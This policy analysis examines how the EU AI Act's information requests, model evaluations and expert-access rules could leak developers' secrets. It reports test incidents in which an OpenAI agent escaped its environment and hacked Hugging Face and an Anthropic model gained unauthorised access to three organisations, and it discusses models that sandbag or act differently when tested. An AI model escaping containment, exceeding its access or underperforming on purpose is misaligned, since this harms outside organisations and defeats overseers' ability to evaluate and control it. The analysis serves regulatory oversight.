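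A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. It does not count as received if it is unusable, if the Commission cannot verify the signature, or if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". The last rule could cause trouble for an honest provider, because evidence from a cyberattack evaluation may include malware that the model wrote. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow time to fix it, but a careful provider would agree with the Commission in advance on how to send such material safely.

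A provider may use registered mail only when exceptional circumstances make digital transmission "impossible or exceedingly difficult", and hand delivery only if mail is also impracticable. A provider that thinks a document is too sensitive to send over a network has no clear right to bring it to Brussels on paper. It could argue that the lack of a safe channel makes digital transmission exceedingly difficult, but the provision seems to be about technical failures.

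Article 14 also allows for information that arrives continuously through an API, such as usage figures for a model. The Commission decides how this works and for how long, and may invite the provider to suggest an alternative. A continuous feed is riskier than a single document in at least one respect, because the connection stays open and an attacker who gets into it can keep collecting new information until somebody notices.

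### The first requests

The Office gained the power to compel answers on 2 August 2026. Just before that, two leading developers had disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

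Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. These accounts could both be true if the blog post came before the notification.

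Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on Monday 24 August. That fits Euractiv's report of 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

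Reports of the number of recipients differ mainly because the Office asked about two subjects. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about security. On 1 September, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) linked the recent incidents to the requests sent to "dozens" of companies, which could suggest that all of them had to explain their security. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which supports Euractiv's distinction. The number of companies that had to answer the Article 55 questions is not public.

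The Commission also did not name any recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

The copyright questions went to developers that had not published their training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. The security questions covered three areas:

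- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

In a speech to the scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

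She had told Euractiv in August that not every provider would get a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. The Office may therefore hold as much information about a company that received no request, or more, if that company has been answering questions informally for a year.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. According to Constantin's account of the same report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October. They were most likely a second, more specific round after the general requests of August,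 although it is unclear from the published accounts whether either company also received questions in August.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As of 6 December 2026, both companies had replied and the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

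OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal objection, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. Even if the incidents fall outside the Act, the Office has a reasonable argument for asking about them, because a company that could not contain a model in a test may be using the same security for models it has already released. The Office's file may therefore include information about unreleased models, which is likely to be worth more to a thief than information about released ones.

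### Must a company answer a "simple request"?

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". To a competition lawyer, this sounds almost optional. Under Regulation (EC) No 1/2003, the EU's main law on competition investigations, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. A company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can be fined for not answering only if the Commission has issued a decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes the same distinction.

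Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 punishes failure to comply with such a request, without requiring a decision first. Virkkunen had also said in advance that requests "will become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Euractiv, however, described the Act as also having a second stage, in which a company that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends another request. The text of the Act contains no such stage.

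A company could make one plausible argument that it cannot be fined for ignoring a request. Article 91 requires the request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not the fine for failing to answer. That wording closely resembles the Digital Services Act's rule for simple requests, and a company might claim it was never warned that it could be fined for not answering. A court would probably reject this argument because Articles 91 and 101 plainly state the duty and the penalty. But the argument gives the Commission a good reason to send a reminder before it fines anyone, and Euractiv may have been describing that practice.

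The title therefore does not weaken the duty to answer. Providers had to reply to the August requests, and ignoring one was risky even if the Commission was likely to ask again.

### What one model's file could contain

Suppose an American developer has signed the Code, released a frontier model and answered a request about an incident. The table shows what the AI Office might then hold. An "intruder" is anyone who wants to break into the developer's computers or get around the model's safeguards. The ratings are rough judgements and would differ between developers.

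| Document in the file | Already public? | Value to a competitor | Value to an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Low | Low |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Rarely | High | Low |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | In outline | High | Low |
| Data sources, amounts and filtering | In summary | High | Some: shows where to plant harmful data for the next model |
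| Computing power, training time and energy use | Sometimes | Some | Low |
| Full evaluation results with sample outputs | Main results only | Some | Some, or high if the samples are dangerous in themselves |
| Records of how testers defeated the safeguards | Rarely in detail | Some | High while the methods still work |
| How the developer monitors use of the model | In outline | Some | High: shows what the monitoring would miss |
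| Protection of weights, networks and buildings | In outline | Low | High |
| Incident report with causes | Sometimes | Some | High until the developer fixes the weakness |

The commercial secrets are mostly in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. The documents most useful to an intruder come from Article 55, make up a much smaller part of the file, and hardly overlap with the first group. The August questions about copyright mainly concerned the first group, while those about security and monitoring concerned the second. A developer's detailed answer about how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them from the developer, even if the Office never held a copy of the weights.

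The ratings change considerably for an open-weight model. Its architecture is public, nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, and users can often remove the safeguards by retraining the model. But the developer's commercial secrets about data and training methods remain valuable.

The file would also contain documents that the developer did not write. Companies that build on a model can allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the Office has a separate tool for whistleblowers. A victim of an incident might supply its own server logs. Losing such a document could expose someone other than the developer, such as an employee who reported a security failure.

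If the European Commission opens proceedings against a developer and sends it preliminary findings, the Commission can lawfully disclose part of its file. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted. Under the Commission's implementing rules, a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the developer can normally read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not show them to the developer, and the Commission can require them to read sensitive documents on its premises. In exceptional cases, it can also withhold or redact a document. Anyone who volunteers a document for the proceedings agrees to this kind of access, so a hacked company that hands over its logs should expect the developer's outside lawyers to see them.

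Much of the file becomes less sensitive with time, but a document's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be to lose. A method for getting around a safeguard has little use once the developer has blocked it, and design choices that were secret in 2026 may be common practice by 2028. Descriptions of buildings, network layouts and staff procedures may stay useful for longer because companies change them less often than they release models.

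## Can the Commission and its outside experts reach source code and model weights?

The rules allow them to. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission test a general-purpose model itself, as well as read documents about it. The Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations, Regulation 2026/1755, lists source code and model weights among the things the Commission may demand access to. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used this power.

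### When the Commission may test a model

The Commission may evaluate a model to check that its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, and it does not have to request documents first. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board beforehand, so officials from 27 countries may hear of an evaluation before the provider does.

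Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power covers models before their release. That is doubtful for a model the company has never put on the market, because the Act exempts testing and development.

Article 92 of the AI Act requires a request for access to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission makes the request by formal decision, which specifies the technical means of access. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could make an automated test of several thousand runs impractical by responding slowly. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for ignoring a request for information.

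A provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. When the Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026, the business association AI & Partners objected that companies had no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The Commission did not add a way to do so. It also rejected a request from BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, to make a "structured dialogue" with the provider compulsory before any demand for access, so the dialogue remains optional.

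After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Because an evaluation can have such consequences, providers have a strong incentive to do well in the tests, which matters for the dispute about logging below.

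### How deep the access can go

The implementing regulation lists several kinds of access without defining them. The table gives their most likely meaning.

| Kind of access | What an evaluator could do with it | What a thief could gain through it |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send the model questions and read its answers | Use of the model until someone closes the account |
| "Internal access" | Use the tools and model versions that the provider's staff use | Use of versions with fewer safeguards |
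| Source code | Check how engineers trained the model and how they run it | Trade secrets, and software flaws to exploit |
| Model weights | Study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | The model itself, if the thief can get a copy out |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the provider runs and protects the model | Knowledge of the network, and perhaps a route to the weights |
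| "System state" | See and change what the model is working with during a test, such as its instructions | Mainly the provider's hidden instructions |

The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation does not treat that as an upper limit. AI & Partners called this "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". The inconsistency could help careful companies, because an evaluator with an employee's account cannot download the weights if the developer's systems prevent all employees from doing so.

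BSA worried that the power to "modify" the system state would let evaluators alter a model that customers were using. The final text refers to modifying that state "during interaction with the model", which suggests a change within a test session. BSA's concern about hosting is stronger, because many developers rent computers from cloud companies and may have no right to let an inspector into them. Those computers may also hold other customers' data. The Commission did not resolve this or clarify what hosting means for an open-weight model, which thousands of unrelated organisations may be running.

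### Working with the weights or receiving a copy

"Access to model weights" could mean that an evaluator runs programs that read the weights on the provider's computers, or that the provider sends the Commission a copy. If the weights stay on the provider's computers, a thief who steals the evaluator's password still has to move a very large file past the provider's defences. If the Commission or an outside expert holds a copy, the thief only has to get past that holder's defences, and the provider may never find out.

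The implementing regulation does not settle which of these the Commission may demand. It never mentions copying, transferring or storing weights, and its references to employees' access and to the hosting infrastructure suggest that the drafters had in mind work on the provider's own systems. But the list of kinds of access is open-ended, and the Commission decides the "technical means" and "conditions" in each case. The regulation also sets out how a company submits source code digitally when it replies to preliminary findings, so the drafters evidently expected some code to leave the company.

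The Commission would find it difficult to justify demanding a copy of the model if the same tests could run on the provider's machines. The access requested must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Article 78 limits authorities to data that is "strictly necessary". The Commission would have a better case if it suspected the provider of interfering with the tests. Even then, it would need expensive hardware to run a frontier model, and if it rented that hardware, a cloud company would also hold a copy.

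It is also unclear whether evaluators must delete what they create. An evaluator might, for example, retrain a model to remove its safeguards and test how much it could help someone build a weapon. The retrained model would be more dangerous than the original, but the duty to delete applies to "the data collected", which may not cover it.

### Do evaluators need the weights?

The main argument for deep access is that a model's answers can mislead. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, argues that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for finding risks that API tests would miss. It cites the evaluation of OpenAI's o3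 model by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

This example shows that API access can be too limited, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators need the weights. By Uuk's own account, METR lacked access to the model's internal reasoning, the text it generates before answering. A provider can supply that text without giving access to the weights. The better argument for access to weights is that it lets evaluators retrain the model, or examine its calculations, to find abilities that don't show up in the text it produces.

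Uuk also asked for access to two configurations of each model, one with its safeguards and one without. Testing only the released version shows how well the safeguards work at the time of the test, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. The final regulation does not mention configurations, but the Commission could probably still obtain the version without safeguards, because providers must give access to "all the elements" of the model necessary for the evaluation.

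BSA argued that regulators should not have access to weights at all. It made three main points:

- Regulators elsewhere expect developers to guard their weights closely, and compulsory access works against that.
- Governments with weaker security or hostile aims could copy the EU's demand.
- The Code of Practice lets companies offer outside evaluators an API, testing on the premises or secure hardware instead.

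The concern about precedent seems reasonable, since a developer that has given the Commission access to its weights will find it harder to refuse regulators in another large market. The Code is less relevant because it covers companies' voluntary commitments, while Article 92 exists for cases in which the Commission does not want to rely on the company.

BSA and Uuk may also disagree less than it seems. BSA accepts "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody", in which evaluators can run programs on the weights but cannot take them away. This access would meet most of the needs Uuk describes. BSA's objection applies most strongly to copies, which Uuk did not ask for.

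The trade associations also questioned whether the Commission had the legal power to go this far. An implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to it, as the Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (Case C-65/13, 2014). Article 92 already allows access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so BSA's request to delete source code from the list was unlikely to succeed. Weights fit fairly naturally under the same words, but the power to switch off logging is easier to challenge.

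### The dispute over logging

A log records who connected to a computer, when, and what they did there. Companies depend on logs to notice intruders, because an odd log entry may be the only sign that someone is using a stolen password. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

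Uuk supported this power because a provider that can watch the tests can adapt to them. It could train the model on the questions, or recognise the Commission's account and make the model behave better for it. Logs would also reveal which risks the Commission was worried about. The Commission is paying contractors to develop tests that only it will have, and the provider could get all the questions from one logged run.

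CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) opposes disabling logs. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, argued that doing so conflicts with the duty under Article 55 to protect models with systemic risk against attack. It added that data protection, cybersecurity and financial regulators may also expect companies to keep logs. BSA objected that a provider without logs cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose.

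Separating the logs by what they record would resolve much of this conflict. The Commission has good reason to stop a provider from recording the content of the Commission's tests, but much less reason to stop it from recording which account connected, from where, and how much data left the network. Those connection records reveal little about the tests and could expose someone copying the weights. The regulation's wording covers both kinds of log. The condition that disabling must be "necessary" ought to protect most security logs, but the Commission decides what is necessary, at least until a court reviews its decision.

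The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log while the provider's is off, which is probably the most serious gap in the rules on access. If nobody keeps a log, a thief using an evaluator's account could go unnoticed, and the provider would struggle to prove that the leak came from the evaluation, which it would need to do to claim compensation. The provider could at least argue that it did not breach Article 55, since it was obeying an order.

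BSA proposed that the Commission and the provider agree on a logging protocol, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled environments in which logging continues. The Commission adopted neither as a general rule, but it sets the conditions of access in each decision, so it could still accept such an arrangement there.

### What the consultation changed

Not everyone who responded to the draft objected. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed it as a "well-structured procedural framework". The main changes, judging from PPC Land's quotations from the draft and the criticisms that respondents made of it, were these:

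| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | No stated link to the purpose of the evaluation | "Appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not a limit |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Experts' earlier contracts with providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
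| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Experts' duties of cybersecurity and deletion | General reference to Article 78 | Article 78(2) expressly applies |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No procedure | "Reasoned observations" |
| Ending an expert's appointment | No provision | Three grounds |

The industry got more of what it wanted on experts than on access. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft only seemed to make the list of types of access open-ended, and the Commission responded by making it explicitly open-ended. Dropping "and remove" was a small but useful concession, because a company can switch disabled logging back on as soon as the evaluators leave, whereas removing it might have meant dismantling part of the company's security system or erasing old records.

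### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can carry out an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts through a public call for expressions of interest, and may keep a standing list so that it can appoint people without a new call. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire evaluators through a public tender.

Article 92 expressly lets the Commission appoint evaluators from the panel, which weakens CCIA Europe's objection that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. CCIA Europe's concern about impartiality is stronger, because a panel member who voted to raise an alarm about a model might then have to judge whether the alarm was justified.

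When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk thought this too weak, noting that the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years. Yet he also proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. This would help the Commission find staff, but someone who has just left one developer is unusually well placed to understand and use another's secrets.

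The same problem arises when an expert leaves. Uuk asked for a 12-month ban on working for model providers after an appointment, but the Commission did not include one. Professional secrecy still binds former experts, but people cannot be expected to forget what they have read, as the Court recognised in SEP. The regulation sets stricter rules for the outside lawyers and technical advisers who read the Commission's file for a company facing a fine. If one of them goes to work for that company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, they must promptly inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. An evaluator who has worked with a model's weights has no equivalent duty.

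CCIA Europe also pointed out that one expert could evaluate several competing companies. The Commission must now take earlier appointments into account, but it can still appoint the same expert again, and the shortage of evaluators makes this likely. A thief could then gain more from one expert's files than from any one company's report.

### Security checks and objections

Experts must promise to keep sensitive information confidential and to maintain "appropriate security protocols" throughout their appointment. Before appointing someone, the Commission must assess whether that person has such protocols or can use somebody else's, but it does not have to reject an expert who does poorly. The regulation sets no technical standard and requires no certificate, audit or inspection. CCIA Europe had asked for a mandatory requirement that the Commission would verify. The regulation instead expressly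 applies Article 78(2), which includes duties of cybersecurity and deletion.

A provider may send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it believes that an appointed expert does not meet the Act's criteria, which are expertise, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The criteria do not include security, so a provider that knows an expert's laboratory was recently hacked would have to argue that careless security shows a lack of diligence. The observations come after the appointment and do not pause the evaluation. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to tell the provider who the experts are, although the procedure makes little sense if the provider does not know.

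The Commission may end an appointment in any of these situations:

- A material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.
- The expert fails to maintain adequate measures to protect confidential information.
- A provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The standard of proof for providers is very high, and even if a provider meets it, the Commission "may" act but is not required to. The clause also mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of the article, when the right to submit them is in paragraph 5. A court would almost certainly read the reference as meaning paragraph 5.

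Outside evaluators may get deeper and longer access in future. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations". These evaluations would give outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop's topics include access to training data, incident records and models used only internally. Evaluators who work inside a company's systems have less need to take files away, which lowers the risk of theft. But they would also learn a great deal, and revoking their access would not remove that knowledge. The AI Office is considering rotating individual evaluators to keep them independent, but each rotation would increase the number of people who know the company's secrets.

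The AI Office is separately developing a way to score the evaluators that providers bring in under Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the scores would cover qualifications and independence. Adding information security would be sensible, since some organisations will probably work for both providers and the Commission.

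### Contractors hired by tender

The AI Office already has outside help. In 2025 it sought contractors through a €9,080,000 tender, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divided the work into six lots. Four cover systemic risks that providers must also assess, from chemical and biological weapons to harmful manipulation. A fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software, methods and cloud support for testing AI agents. Contractors on the risk lots describe how a disaster might happen, build private tests for the Commission and brief it on new developments. On request, they carry out adversarial testing and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

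FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists assessments of frontier models among its deliverables. The other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and SecureBio, which develops tests of biological risk and says its own work will last three years (SecureBio, 2026). One contract can therefore spread sensitive work across six organisations. The Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) announced work on the sociotechnical lot.

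The rules for independent experts apply to these contractors when the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission must then check their independence and security as described above. These checks do not cover a contractor that only writes tests and never sees a provider's private information, but its contract and the general duty in Article 78 still bind it.

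Such a contractor can still hold dangerous information. A realistic account of how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon could give a terrorist ideas. A leaked test would lose much of its value, because developers could train their models to pass it. Enforcement therefore creates new secrets in addition to those it collects from companies. These new secrets belong to the Commission, and providers have little reason to help protect them.

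### What the scientific panel can see

The Commission announced the appointment of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, and most of them work in universities. Membership does not entitle anyone to read a provider's documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, lays down a procedure for obtaining them:

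1. The Commission chooses a member to lead a particular task, called the rapporteur, and up to two contributors. It considers conflicts of interest and security concerns when it does so.
2. The rapporteur obtains the support of at least one third of the members, which means 20 on a full panel.
3. The rapporteur asks the AI Office for the information. The request must show that the task would be impossible without it, and that the amount and detail do not exceed what the task requires.
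4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
5. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the provider an ordinary request for information under Article 91.
6. Before seeing the reply, the rapporteur declares in writing that they will use it only for the stated purpose, and describes how they will keep it confidential. The Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.
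7. The Office makes the information available by secure means, for a limited time, to the rapporteur and contributors only.

The 20 panel members who support a request do not get to read the answer, so at most three people outside the Commission see it. The Office must report regularly to the AI Board on requests and its decisions about them, which should discourage careless requests.

The procedure covers only information that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf. If the AI Office asks a panel member for advice and shows them a model report it already holds, the general duty of confidentiality applies, but it is unclear whether the time limit and written declaration do. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, the 2026 regulation governs their access instead. Because the Commission chooses the evaluator, that member could get employee-level access to a whole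 model without any vote, although they would need the support of 20 colleagues to initiate a request for a single document.

### Alerts and help for national authorities

The panel can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and have the approval of a simple majority of members, which is 31 on a full panel. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand changes or close the alert. If it acts, it first informs the AI Board, and the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

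Confidential evidence is hard to use in this process. Suppose a rapporteur reads a provider's test results and concludes that the model is dangerous. At least 30 other members must vote for the alert, but the rules forbid the rapporteur to show them the results. The rapporteur could ask them to trust a vague summary, or give enough detail to persuade them and risk breaching confidentiality. The panel will probably rely on alerts based on public information, which avoid this problem.

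The AI Office must provide a secure interface for the panel to send it alerts and their evidence. This protects alerts when they are sent, but members draft and debate them beforehand, and the regulation leaves the details of that stage to the panel's own rules of procedure. If members debate an alert by ordinary email, copies of it may be stored in 60 inboxes.

National market surveillance authorities can also ask the panel for help. The authority must explain why it needs the panel, and the AI Office has two weeks to decide, taking into account the experts' availability and whether other countries also need them. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. A French authority investigating the hiring tool from Lyon might then show its file to experts in Poland, Ireland and Spain. The rules on secure access do not cover such a file, because they apply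 only to information from model providers. The experts must keep the file confidential, but the French authority has to arrange a safe way to share it.

### Weak points in the panel's security

The most obvious weakness is that experts describe their own safeguards. The AI Office can refuse access if the description worries it, but the regulation doesn't require it to check whether the description is true. Most rapporteurs will be honest, but they may be wrong about how secure their computers are, especially if a university department manages them. The regulation's articles also require the declaration and description only from the rapporteur, although the contributors see the same material. The preamble refers to "requesting members" in the plural, so the drafters may have meant to include contributors.

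The regulation does not require experts to use computers issued or inspected by the Commission. How much this matters depends on the "secure means" the AI Office provides. If experts can read a document on the Commission's system but cannot download it, a thief who took over an expert's laptop could photograph pages one by one but would find no stored file. If experts can download the document, it is as exposed as everything else on the laptop. The preamble calls for means that are "fit for purpose" and of an "appropriately high standard", which allows either option.

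Experts must also follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information, which prescribe how to store, send and destroy protected documents. These rules are a stronger safeguard than the experts' declarations, but they help only if the AI Office marks a provider's documents correctly before passing them on. An expert who breaks the rules may lose their place on the panel, which is a mild penalty for someone whose main job is elsewhere.

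Finally, anyone can find out who the experts are. The regulation requires the European Commission to publish their names, CVs and declarations of interest, and its website offers the biographies and declarations as a single download. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to write a convincing fake email, or to work out which member might welcome a well-paid consultancy. The public documents do not have to show who is handling which file, but the biographies make it easier to guess. If the panel had to study how developers protect their weights, the members with cybersecurity backgrounds would be the obvious targets.

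Keeping the members' names secret would probably do more harm than good. Many members are well known for their work on AI risk, so an attacker could guess some of the names, while journalists and providers would lose the chance to spot conflicts of interest. It would be more useful for the Commission to withhold the names of those working on a particular task until the task is finished. The 2026 regulation requires experts who evaluate models to declare their interests, but it does not expressly require the Commission to publish the declarations, as Uuk had wanted it to. The Commission can therefore withhold an evaluator's name while the evaluator still has access to a model.

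## What information reaches national authorities?

National authorities get most of their information about AI systems from the companies that provide them. They can demand a high-risk system's technical documentation and data, and they receive reports of serious incidents. Documents about general-purpose models are harder to get and usually come through the AI Office. The 2026 amendment made the Office solely responsible for many AI systems, so national authorities now depend on it for information about those too.

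### Files on high-risk systems

Article 74 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to the systems' documentation and to the data used to train and test them. This access must be relevant to the authority's tasks and limited to what those tasks require. The documentation covers each system's design, development, testing, risk management and protection against attack. Authorities can also ask for the logs that a system records automatically while in use.

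A leak of training data may harm the people described in it more than the company that supplied it. For example, a firm may train a hiring tool on thousands of real job applications, and a theft from the authority would expose the applicants. Article 74 allows authorities to examine data remotely, such as through an API, so that they don't have to store their own copy, but it does not require them to do so.

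To see a system's source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- Tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or have proved insufficient.

The Commission does not have to try other methods first when it investigates a model's systemic risks.

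Article 74 does not mention model weights. An authority that wanted the weights of a small model inside a hiring tool would have to rely on the EU's general product-checking law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which gives access to "embedded software" where this is necessary to check compliance. It is unclear whether weights count as software. Private testing companies acting as notified bodies have a clearer right to see weights than public authorities do. Annex VII of the Act, which governs outside assessments of some biometric systems, lets notified bodies see a trained model's parameters as a last resort.

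Authorities can also get information without asking the provider. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. If an authority discovers a way to fool a face-recognition system, its notes could be as useful to a criminal as anything in the provider's file.

Which authority receives a file depends on what the AI system does. The regulator that already checks medical devices normally checks the AI in them, and financial supervisors check systems that banks use in their financial services. For police, migration, justice and election systems, countries must choose a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. Hiring tools fall into none of these groups, so each country decides which authority checks them.

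National authorities then pass some of this information on to other bodies. Market surveillance authorities must report annually to the Commission and national competition authorities on anything that might interest the competition authorities. Supervisors of certain banks should also tell the European Central Bank about findings relevant to its work.

Authorities will have little to use these powers on until the first high-risk rules start in December 2027. Only one of the planned technical standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Nobody therefore knows exactly what a typical high-risk file will contain.

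Companies may also volunteer information about systems they have not yet released. By August 2027, every country should have a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI systems. A start-up that joins one may show officials a product its competitors don't know about.

### Incident reports

Article 73 of the Act (as reproduced by Osborne Clarke) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering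 the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

A national authority that receives an incident report must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident breached fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect those rights. An incident that affects people in five countries could require reports to five authorities, each of which would pass its report on.

### Documents about general-purpose models

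Article 53(1)(a) requires model providers to supply their technical documentation, on request, to the AI Office "and the national competent authorities". A literal reading would let dozens of authorities each collect a description of the same model's architecture, training and data. The provider's EU representative must also keep a copy available to them.

This route is much weaker than it looks because only the Commission can enforce model providers' duties. A developer that refused a national authority's request might be breaching Article 53, but the authority would have to ask the Commission to enforce it. Large developers will probably refer national authorities to the AI Office, while smaller ones may send the requested file.

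Providers of models with systemic risk must also send their incident reports to national authorities "as appropriate". The Act does not explain when that is appropriate. If a model helped cause a power cut in Portugal, it would make sense to report this to the Portuguese authority. But if a model escaped from a test environment in California, it is hard to say which of the 27 countries should be told, and the provider might reasonably tell only the Office.

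The most reliable route is Article 75(3). It applies when a market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside. The authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. It can then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the Office does not already have the information, it must obtain it from the developer within the same period.

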